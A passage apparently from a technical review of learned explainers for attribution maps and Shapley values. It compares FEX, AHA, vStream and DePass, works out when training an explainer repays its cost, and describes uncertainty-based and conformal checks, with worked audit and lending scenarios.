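| FastSHAP, 50,000 images | 0.459 | 0.708 | 0.481 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| AttLRP | 0.365 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 106.8 | 2.0 |
| RISE | 0.504 | 0.723 | 0.302 | 260.2 | 15.9 |
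| Integrated Gradients | 0.428 | 0.722 | 0.371 | 311.9 | 24.5 |
| GradSHAP | 0.460 | 0.707 | 0.496 | 313.2 | 7.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.554 | 0.555 | 0.446 | 14.9 | 1.9 |

AttLRP passes relevance scores backwards through a transformer, RISE averages random masks weighted by the model's output, and GradSHAP averages gradients over several baselines.

FEX's reported savings of 97% in time and 70% in memory are relative to RISE, Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP. The time saving depends on how many queries those methods make, which was 100 per image here. Grad-CAM took about twice as long as FEX but used slightly less memory.

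The comparison with FastSHAP is less favourable to FEX than the top row suggests. When both were trained on 50,000 images, FEX did clearly better on the measure that removes the most important patches first, but slightly worse on the other two. Pan and colleagues didn't train FastSHAP on the full data set because it was too slow. They also describe FastSHAP as limited by pseudo-labels from SHAP, although its loss needs only model outputs on subsets of features.

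In the ablations, using five masks per image gave a better score than using one (0.322 against 0.338 with the most important patches first, where lower is better), and using ten did not improve it further. Removing the class term worsened the score to 0.390, and the explainer could no longer separate a golden retriever from a Siamese cat in the same image. On movie reviews, with a BERT sentiment classifier as the target, FEX did better than RISE, Grad-CAM and AttLRP when words were added in order of importance.

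### AHA: learning the order of removal

*Deletion* and *insertion* are the most common tests of importance maps for images. Both sort the pixels from most to least important. Deletion replaces them in that order with a blank reference, such as black or a blurred copy, and averages the class probability along the way:

$$\text{del}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}f_t\big(x\text{ without its top }k\text{ pixels}\big).$$

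Insertion starts from the blank reference, adds pixels in the same order that deletion removes them, and averages the probability in the same way. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. *Learn to Rank* proposes Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), which trains an explainer to minimise the deletion score minus the insertion score.

Sorting hinders gradient descent because a small change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged. AHA therefore replaces the sort with a soft assignment of image regions to ranks. Region $i$ has score $a_i$, and rank $j$ of $K$ has a target value $p_j$ that falls evenly from 1 to $1/K$. The similarity between them is $-(a_i-p_j)^2$. The method adds random Gumbel noise to the similarities, divides by a temperature and exponentiates. It then rescales the rows and columns of the resulting matrix in turn until each sums to 1, a procedure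 called Gumbel-Sinkhorn. A region's visibility in the soft mask for the top $k$ is the sum of its shares of the first $k$ ranks.

If two regions score 0.9 and 0.6, the temperature is 1 and there is no noise, the soft mask for the top region shows the first region at 54% and the second at 46%. The scores would have to differ by about 9.2 for the mask to show the first at 99%. Training therefore favors large gaps between scores, so the size of a score partly reflects the temperature. As with the Concrete relaxation, the target model receives partly visible regions during training, but the metrics use hard masks.

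Each training step has five parts.

1. Run the explainer on an image and a class to obtain a score for every pixel.
2. Lay a grid over the image, with a random offset and 7 to 28 cells per side, and average the scores in each cell.
3. Compute the soft ranking with 30 rounds of rescaling, and build deletion and insertion images at 16 points along it.
4. Run the frozen target model on those images. The loss is its average probability on the deletion images minus that on the insertion images, plus a small penalty on isolated peaks in the map.
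5. Backpropagate through the target model and update the explainer.

The grid prevents the explainer from exploiting individual pixels, and varying the grid size avoids bias towards particular cells. The explainer consists of a frozen DINOv3 network, which learned visual features without labels, and a trainable decoder that produces the map. For a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, training on ImageNet took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs.

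The insertion half of the loss has a LEX form. Suppose a selector draws $k$ uniformly from 1 to $N$ and shows the top $k$ pixels. Then

$$\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}f_t\big(x\text{ with only its top }k\text{ pixels}\big)=\sum_z p_\gamma(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(t\mid x,z),$$

and the right-hand side is the probability LEX gives the label before taking the logarithm. The average mask size is fixed at $(N+1)/2$, which replaces the penalty. Because AHA averages these probabilities over images without taking logs, images with low probabilities have less influence than in LEX.

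The deletion half has no LEX counterpart because, like Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game, it scores the *hidden* part of the image. It still helps to rank patches. If an irrelevant branch patch is added to the two-patch junco, the order head, tail, branch has an insertion score of 0.933, and head, branch, tail has 0.917. Their deletion scores are 0.367 and 0.633. Deletion therefore gives a much stronger reason than insertion to rank both the head and the tail above the branch.

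Users can also refine the explainer on a single image by taking a few gradient steps on the same loss without the noise. The next table shows results for the predicted class on 50,000 ImageNet images, averaged over black, grey and blurred references.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.547 |
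| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.006 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |

TIS runs the transformer on many subsets of its patches, MDA optimises the metrics separately for each image, and LeGrad uses gradients of attention scores. Unrefined AHA had the lowest deletion score among the one-pass and per-input methods, but TIS had a clearly higher insertion score. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, unrefined AHA had a better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.174 against 0.275) but a worse insertion score (0.591 against 0.627).

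### Streaming attribution for models that reason about images

Vision-language models accept images along with text, and some write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. A user who wants to know which part of a diagram supports each step would need a new map every few seconds. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) train a small estimator, vStream, to produce these maps while the model is still writing.

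They define importance by removal. To remove an image region, they block all attention to its tokens in every layer of the language model. For a stretch of text $S$, such as one reasoning step, the effect is the fall in the log-probability of the words the model originally wrote:

$$\Delta(S)=\log p(S\mid x)-\log p(S\mid x\text{ with the regions blocked}).$$

Measuring this directly takes one extra run of the model per region. vStream predicts it from attention weights the model has already computed. For each region $k$, it averages the attention from the words in $S$ to the region separately for each head in each layer, which gives a list of numbers $\mathbf{f}_{S,k}$. For a model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer, the list has 1,152 numbers. The region's score is $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}_{S,k}$, so the explainer consists only of $\mathbf{w}$, which has one weight for each head in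 each layer.

Training uses 2,000 examples that the model answered correctly.

1. Group the image tokens into 16 to 128 regions by clustering their DINOv3 features, so that objects and blocks of text tend to stay whole.
2. Block 32 random sets of regions and measure $\Delta(S)$ for each set.
3. Predict each effect as the sum of the blocked regions' scores.
4. Adjust $\mathbf{w}$ to maximise the correlation between predicted and measured effects.

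The published formulas multiply blocked regions by −1 and visible ones by +1, which would give the most important regions the lowest scores. Summing over the blocked regions avoids this. Collecting the data and training took about 4.5 hours on one GPU.

During use, a background process stores the attention weights as the model generates text. After each step, the process computes the region scores while the model generates the next step. The estimator can then use DINOv3's attention to spread each region's score over its patches. Clustering the regions adds about 45 milliseconds per image.

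This objective can't be written as a LEX likelihood. Kang and colleagues show that maximising the correlation is equivalent to least squares after the best rescaling of the predictions. The objective therefore corresponds to a normal likelihood for the measured effects, with the log-probabilities treated as data. The random sets don't depend on $\mathbf{w}$, so no selector learns which masks to draw. vStream is closer to LIME with a shared linear network. If each region is blocked with probability ½, vStream's target for the junco's head is 1.13, compared with 0.05 when only the head is blocked.

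The following results are averages over five kinds of task for the model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

| Method | Rank correlation with measured effects | Fall in log-probability without the top five regions | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
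| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

AttnLRP passes relevance backwards through the attention layers. TAM multiplies attention by the size of the vectors it passes on. On three other models, vStream was again about equal to these two methods in quality and roughly 100 times faster than the gradient methods.

Random scores have a rank correlation of 0.31 here, though it would normally be near zero. This is probably because the study sums each baseline's scores over the tokens in a region, so large regions get high totals, and removing a large region tends to have a large effect. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the correlations themselves.

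### Whether attention maps are enough

Average attention and vStream start from the same attention weights, but average attention reaches a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.72 for vStream. Raw attention maps therefore do worse largely because they count every head equally, when only some heads affect the output.

An attention head can attend strongly to a region and still pass on almost nothing from it, because the contribution also depends on the region's value vector. TAM includes the size of that vector and reaches 0.69 without training. On Qwen3-VL, vStream explained 65% of the variance in the measured effects. A neural network with 256 times as many parameters explained 67%, so a larger estimator on the same inputs would gain little. Part of the unexplained variance probably comes from interactions between regions, which additive scores can't represent. In a comparison across all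 models, direct ablation reached a correlation of only 0.72, and vStream reached 0.70.

Removing a region means blocking attention to it, so the training target also favours attention as an input. The vision encoder mixes information between neighbouring patches before this blocking happens, so the visible tokens may still carry information about the blocked region. The scores therefore describe how the model uses image tokens, and only indirectly how it uses pixels.

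vStream takes as input the attention weights that the target model produces during the run being explained, so its inputs change when the model does. This is a clear advantage over the explainers in FEX and AHA, which receive only the image and, for AHA, a class. If the target model changes, those explainers produce the same maps until they are trained further.

The learned weights depend on the task. An estimator trained only on mathematics reached a correlation of 0.54 on documents, compared with 0.70 for one trained on documents. Training on a mixture of all five task types raised the correlation on documents to 0.74. An estimator trained on natural images reached 0.67 on radiology questions, about the same as AttnLRP's 0.66. The choice of regions also affects the results. Clustering with features from CLIP, another vision network, instead of DINOv3 lowered the average correlation from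 0.72 to 0.63.

### Scores that are partly built in

AHA's training loss is an approximation of deletion minus insertion, so good results on those metrics mainly confirm that training worked. *Learn to Rank* also reports other tests, which show how far the advantage extends. The first three rows use 5,000 images with confident predictions, and the last uses object outlines and a transformer with 32-pixel patches. Higher is better in every row, and none of the AHA results include refinement.

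| Test | AHA | MDA | TIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.716 | 0.624 | 0.565 |
| ROAD: removed pixels interpolated from their surroundings | 0.555 | 0.498 | 0.543 |
| MAS: also takes the size of the scores into account | 0.471 | 0.497 | 0.230 |
| Overlap with object outlines | 0.667 | 0.702 | 0.586 |

AHA's lead over TIS falls from 0.151 on the training metric to 0.012 on ROAD, which changes only what replaces the removed pixels. MDA, which optimises the same metrics for each image, overtakes AHA on MAS and on object outlines. AHA's maps are good on all four tests, but most of its lead over TIS in the first row seems to come from training on the metric with similar replacements for the removed pixels.

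Overlap with objects is independent of the training loss, but it doesn't show that the target model used the object, because DINOv3 features separate objects well on their own. In a transfer test, an explainer trained for the 32-pixel transformer scored 0.650 on the 16-pixel one, above the 0.624 of MDA maps optimised for the 16-pixel model. *Learn to Rank* presents this as robust transfer. It also means that a map can score well while containing little that is specific to the model it explains.

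In the paper's best test, the researchers planted a known cause for the classifier's predictions. They fine-tuned the classifier with a white circle in every training picture of sunglasses, until it correctly classified every sunglasses picture with the circle. The AHA explainer, trained on the original classifier, still highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses. Its map moved to the circle over five refinement steps on the altered classifier. Refinement can therefore reveal a shortcut that the one-pass map misses, though the paper supports this only with example images and gives no success rate.

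FEX's training objective is less closely tied to its tests. It uses the probability that the *visible* patches support, which resembles the curve that removes the least important patches first. FEX led RISE by only 0.007 on that curve. Its larger lead, 0.043 over AttLRP, came from removing the most important patches first, which the loss doesn't directly optimize. The object outlines are again a separate check, but FEX led AttLRP by only 0.007 on them.

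vStream's two main measures both use the removal operation it trained on. AttnLRP and TAM come close without that training, so the agreement between methods supports the scores somewhat. On object outlines, all three overlapped by 0.27 on ImageNet pictures. Kang and colleagues regard this as a poor test of attribution, because the evidence a model uses need not cover a whole object.

The important regions changed more from step to step in wrong answers than in correct ones, and a measure of this change predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.69 after 30% of the reasoning. This is useful evidence from outside the training objective, but some of the change may be estimation error, because the estimator learned only from correct answers and its accuracy fell on incorrect ones after about 20% of the reasoning. The account of hallucinated objects is also inconsistent, since the measurements show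 attribution concentrated on a few regions, while the discussion of failures describes the maps as diffuse.

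## Deciding when a learned explainer is worth training, and when to distrust its output

A learned explainer saves time only if its users need enough maps to recover the time spent training it. If training takes $T$ seconds, a per-input method takes $b$ seconds per map and the explainer takes $c$, the explainer comes out ahead after

$$N^*=\frac{T}{b-c}$$

maps. If $b$ is no larger than $c$, it never does.

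### How many maps repay the training

*Learn to Rank* applies this rule to AHA, the explainer trained on deletion and insertion scores. Training it for one ImageNet transformer took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs, or 16,200 seconds. MDA takes 13.645 seconds per map and AHA takes 0.016, a saving of 13.629 seconds, so the break-even point is 16,200/13.629, or about 1,190 maps. Refining each AHA map for three gradient steps increases its time to 0.547 seconds, which raises the break-even point.

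The table includes three faster methods, with counts from the same formula. The quality column gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, which is 0.473 for AHA without refinement and 0.527 with it.

| Method | Seconds per map | Quality | Break-even, unrefined AHA | Break-even, refined AHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 13.645 | 0.456 | 1,190 | 1,240 |
| TIS | 1.167 | 0.496 | 14,070 | 26,130 |
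| ViT-CX | 0.860 | 0.396 | 19,190 | 51,760 |
| Bidirectional Attention | 0.254 | 0.436 | 68,000 | Never |
| Grad-CAM | 0.014 | 0.212 | Never | Never |
| LeGrad | 0.006 | 0.400 | Never | Never |

ViT-CX scores patches by their effect on the output, and Bidirectional Attention combines attention weights with derivatives.

These break-even counts divide the training time on four GPUs by the time saved per map on one GPU. Someone who pays by the GPU-hour would pay for 18 hours of training, which raises the break-even points against MDA, TIS and ViT-CX to about 4,750, 56,000 and 77,000 maps. These figures are approximate because the GPU used to measure savings was a different model from those used for training.

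Training with 8 points along the deletion and insertion curves instead of 16 took about two hours and lost little quality. This cuts the published counts of maps needed to recover the training time by more than half. The count also depends on the target model. On a transformer with 32-pixel patches, MDA takes only 1.8 seconds per map, so recovering 4.5 hours of training would take about 9,100 maps instead of 1,190, although training would probably be faster there too.

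### Retraining, tuning and data

The formula assumes a single training run, but developers usually need more than one. Trying four settings quadruples $T$. Each new target model also needs a new explainer, so the break-even count must be reached before the model is replaced. A team that replaces its classifier every month and would otherwise use TIS needs at least 14,000 maps a month to break even.

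Reusing an old explainer for a new model sometimes works. In AHA's transfer test, which used only images that both transformers classified correctly, three refinement steps raised the transferred explainer's insertion minus deletion score from 0.650 to 0.739, above the 0.715 of an explainer trained for the new model. On MAS, refinement raised the score only from 0.417 to 0.427, below the trained explainer's 0.471. Two models that both classify an image correctly probably rely on similar evidence, but a developer investigating a new model's mistakes can't assume this.

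Training also requires inputs representative of what the target model will receive, which may be unavailable for a proprietary model. Explainers that learn by regression need precomputed scores as well. A small amount of data can be enough. Yang's text explainer could learn from 10% of the data and gave similar scores when trained on five different samples of that size. Yang also reports that it transfers to other domains. Alkhatib and Boström (*Fast Approximation of Shapley Values with Limited Data*, 2024) give the explainer the target model's prediction as an extra input, and their explainer matches FastSHAP's fidelity with as little as 15% of the training data.

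### Fast methods that need no training

Training an explainer for speed is unnecessary where a gradient method is accurate enough. LeGrad takes less than half as long per map as AHA and scores 0.400 on the metric AHA is trained on, compared with AHA's 0.473. Bidirectional Attention scores 0.436 and takes about 42 minutes to produce 10,000 maps.

Some tabular models have fast, exact methods for computing Shapley values. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) notes that in a linear model, feature $j$ has the value $w_jx_j$ when hidden features are set to zero. For tree-based models, there is TreeSHAP.

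For language models, *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a decomposed forward pass that splits every hidden state into one part per input token and carries the parts through the network separately.

1. Run the model normally and store its attention scores, its neuron activations and the scaling factors of its normalisation layers.
2. At the first layer, assign each token's embedding entirely to that token.
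3. In each attention layer, move the parts between positions using the stored scores. With the scores fixed, this step is linear, so the parts don't interact.
4. In each feedforward layer, divide every neuron's output among the parts, giving more to those that activated the neuron more strongly.
5. At the last layer, multiply each part by the output weights of the predicted word. The results are the tokens' scores, and they add up to the word's raw score.

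Step 4 is a heuristic that uses a softmax to divide a neuron's output among tokens. If two tokens contribute 2 and 0 to the neuron's input, they receive 88% and 12% of its output, even though the second contributed nothing. An exact total doesn't rule out such errors, because the shares always add up to 1. The evidence for the softmax is empirical. On factual prompts to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, masking the 10% of tokens it ranked highest changed the answer's probability by 80.8% on average, compared with 64.8% and 59.4% for two linear rules.

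Masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest also lowered the answer's probability more than masking those chosen by Integrated Gradients, gradient × input or attention weights. The methods were about equal when only the top tokens were kept. DePass took 2 to 7 seconds to attribute an answer to the neurons of one layer, while removing the neurons one at a time took 135 to 321 seconds. Hong and colleagues don't report a similar timing comparison with gradient methods for tokens.

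DePass keeps the attention scores fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended where it did. A word that matters only by directing attention to another word gets no credit, which is a serious gap for control flow features. DePass also needs a lot of memory. A 1,000-token prompt has a million parts per layer, and at 4,096 numbers each they take about 8 GB in 16-bit precision, so long prompts have to be processed in groups. The tests covered Llama and Qwen2 models, none released after 2024.

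Gradients and DePass are better when the user has the model's weights, when the model changes often, or when the question is about a single run, since both methods use that run's internal values. A learned explainer is better when the alternative is a slow removal method and users need each map immediately.

### Good averages and bad single maps

Training minimises average error, but an explainer with a low average error can still produce very poor maps for some inputs. Suppose a feature's correct score is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and the explainer can't tell the two kinds apart. Under squared error, its best output is 0.005 everywhere. The average squared error is then only 0.0025, but the error on the rare inputs is 0.245, about 100 times as high. A larger network helps only if the rare inputs look different from the rest and the training data contain enough of them.

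An explainer's average error on the original data is no longer informative once the data shifts. If a hospital replaces its scanner, nothing in the explainer's training constrains its scores for the new images, so the maps could be wrong but will still look normal.

The target model can also change, as in the sunglasses experiment, where AHA's one-pass map missed the planted circle. The explainer had been trained with neither the circle nor the altered classifier, so either change could have caused the failure. Refinement did find the circle, but it takes 34 times as long as a single pass, so users have to either suspect a problem before running it or spend the extra time on every image.

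### Selective explanations: a score, a threshold and a second estimate

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) proposes keeping the learned explainer for most inputs and using more computation on those where it is likely to be wrong. In one example, a classifier labels a pizza review as negative. The explainer gives no weight to "not amazing" and wrongly highlights "Better than". Combining its scores with a sampled estimate lowers the squared error from 0.31 to 0.07.

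The method first gives each input an uncertainty score, computed in one of two ways. *Deep uncertainty* trains the explainer 20 times from different random seeds, measures how much each feature's score varies across the 20 networks, and averages that variance over features. *Learned uncertainty* trains one additional network to predict the squared distance between the explainer's scores and a sampled estimate. Deep uncertainty multiplies the explainer's training time by 20, which for AHA would mean 90 hours on four GPUs. Like CXPlain's intervals, it also misses errors that all the networks share.

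The threshold comes from held-out data. The user chooses the share $\alpha$ of inputs that will keep the learned explainer's scores, and sets the threshold at that quantile of the uncertainty scores. With 1,000 held-out inputs and $\alpha=0.8$, it is the 800th smallest score. If a sampled estimate takes $n$ model calls and the user can afford $B$ per input on average, the smallest allowable share is

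$$\alpha=\frac{n+1-B}{n}.$$

Sampling 12 random orders for a 100-token text takes 1,201 calls, so re-estimating 20% of the inputs takes about 241 calls per input, averaged over all inputs.

Above the threshold, the final scores mix the explainer's output $\hat\phi$ with the sampled estimate $\tilde\phi$:

$$\lambda\hat\phi+(1-\lambda)\tilde\phi.$$

Inputs with similar uncertainty share one $\lambda$, which the user fits on the held-out data by comparing the mixture with a second sampled estimate $\tilde\phi'$:

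$$\lambda=\frac{\sum\langle\tilde\phi-\tilde\phi',\ \tilde\phi-\hat\phi\rangle}{\sum\|\hat\phi-\tilde\phi\|^2}.$$

If the sampled estimates are unbiased and independent, with variance $V$, and the explainer's squared error is $E$, then $\lambda$ approaches $V/(V+E)$ and the mixture's error approaches $VE/(V+E)$. With $E=0.03$ and $V=0.09$, replacing the explainer's scores with the sampled ones would triple the error, while the mixture lowers it to 0.0225. The second estimate must use fresh random draws, because $\lambda$ would always be zero if it repeated the first.

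Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the method on Shapley values for two tabular data sets (Adult and News) and two text data sets (Yelp reviews and Toxigen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements). Each data set had 4,000 examples, half for training and a quarter each for calibration and testing. The reference scores came from long KernelSHAP runs, with about 8,000 model calls per text.

| Data | Squared error, all inputs | Half with the lowest uncertainty | Other half |
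|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 12 features | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News, 58 features | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

The uncertainty scores separate good from bad explanations well on Adult and Toxigen but only weakly on News. On both text data sets, sorting the inputs by learned uncertainty works nearly as well as sorting them by their true error.

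The mixture had lower error than the explainer alone on all four data sets. On News and Toxigen, replacing the explainer's estimates with the sampled ones raised the error, because the sampled ones were worse. After the method re-estimated 20% of the Yelp reviews, even the worst 4% of explanations had a better rank correlation with the reference than the worst 10% had before. But the average rank correlation on Yelp rose only from about 0.2 to just over 0.3, which is still too low to rely on for the order of individual words.

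Squared error and rank correlation also disagreed on some inputs, so the uncertainty network should learn to predict whichever error matters to the user. Two features of the design call for care:

- The uncertainty network learns from noisy estimates. By the argument that justifies training explainers on noisy targets, it learns the explainer's error plus the variance of the estimate, so it tends to flag inputs on which the sampled estimate is also poor.
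- It trained on the same examples as the explainer, where an explainer that has memorised its targets looks better than it is. Fitting it on separate data would be safer.

The experiments included no images.

### Guarantees from conformal prediction

The threshold controls how many inputs get a second estimate but doesn't by itself limit how wrong the remaining explanations are. Conformal prediction can put a bound on their error. The user measures the explainer's error on held-out inputs that have reference scores, then sorts these errors. With 999 such inputs, the error on a new input is at most the 900th smallest error with a probability of at least 90%.

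*Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression* (Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues, 2023) attaches conformal guarantees to lightweight regression models that imitate SHAP. *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction* (Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson, 2024) extends the idea to estimating the quality of approximations such as FastSHAP's. For images, *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) calibrates how many top-ranked features a map must show for the classifier to keep its prediction. This calibration needs only the classifier's outputs, not reference scores, but the features shown can be enough to preserve the prediction even when the map is inaccurate.

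These guarantees hold on average over inputs. If a group makes up 5% of the inputs, every explanation for that group could exceed the limit without violating a 90% guarantee. The guarantees also require new inputs to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) states this assumption in its proof for intervals around Shapley values. If a hospital changes its scanner, the guarantee no longer applies to the new images.

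### Auditing 200 medical images

If a hospital wants to know which regions of 200 X-rays a vision transformer used, training an explainer makes no sense. At the speeds above, TIS takes about four minutes for all 200 images, and even MDA takes 45. The images should include the model's known mistakes and a random sample of its correct predictions.

TIS is a sensible main method because it removes patches instead of covering them, which avoids the false "healthy" predictions that Sridhar and colleagues found with black patches. For a convolutional network, the auditor would first have to adapt a copy of the classifier to masked images, or fill the hidden regions with realistic content.

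Three checks fit into an afternoon or two:

1. For each image, remove the top-ranked regions and then random regions of the same total size. If the prediction changes about equally in both cases, reject the map.
2. Compute a second map with Bidirectional Attention, which takes less than a minute for the whole set, and look at the images on which the two disagree.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the classifier on X-rays where a small marker in one corner gives away the diagnosis, and confirm that the maps for that copy highlight the marker.

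For images that fail the first check or show strong disagreement, the fallback is a long KernelSHAP run. KernelSHAP needs roughly 100,000 model calls per image to converge on transformers, so ten images would take about 17 minutes at 1,000 calls per second. If the KernelSHAP map fails the removal test, the audit should list the image as unexplained.

A hospital that audited 200 images a day would pass the published break-even point against TIS after 70 days. It would still have little reason to train an explainer, because saving four minutes of computation a day doesn't justify less reliable maps.

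### Explaining every decision of a live service

Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a day from a table with 58 features and has to explain each one. If its model is linear or tree-based, it can compute the explanations with the exact formulas and doesn't need to train an explainer.

A learned explainer for Shapley values is worth training if the lender's model is a neural network. On News, which also has 58 features, the reference scores took about 4 seconds per row on one GPU, so 100,000 rows would need nearly five GPUs running all day. Computing sampled training targets for 4,000 rows took less than an hour. Even with another hour for training and tuning, the explainer would save as much computation as it took to build after about 1,800 explanations, or 2% of the first day's decisions. The lender also wouldn't have to check a Shapley explainer for encoding, as it would a selector,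 but it must still decide what replaces hidden features.

The lender would set the uncertainty threshold so that about 10% of decisions get a second estimate. Sampling 12 orders of 58 features takes 697 model calls for each of these, or an average of 71 calls across all decisions. The service can show the decision at once and deliver the re-estimated explanations a little later. It should mix the two sets of scores, since replacing the first set with the second gave worse results on News.

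Monitoring has to cover errors that the uncertainty score misses:

- Each week, compute reference scores for 200 randomly chosen decisions, plus extra ones from small groups of applicants. If none of the 200 is badly wrong, the true share of bad explanations is below 1.5% with 95% confidence.
- Track the share of decisions above the threshold. A rise from 10% to 20% indicates that applicants have changed, and the lender should recalibrate or retrain.
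- Tie the explainer to one version of the model. When a new version goes live, switch the old explainer off until its replacement has passed the same tests.

During that gap, the lender can fall back on the sampled estimate for every decision. This takes about 800 model calls per second, which a small tabular network can handle. For disputed decisions, the lender should compute the reference scores, since 4 seconds of computation is acceptable when an applicant is challenging the result.
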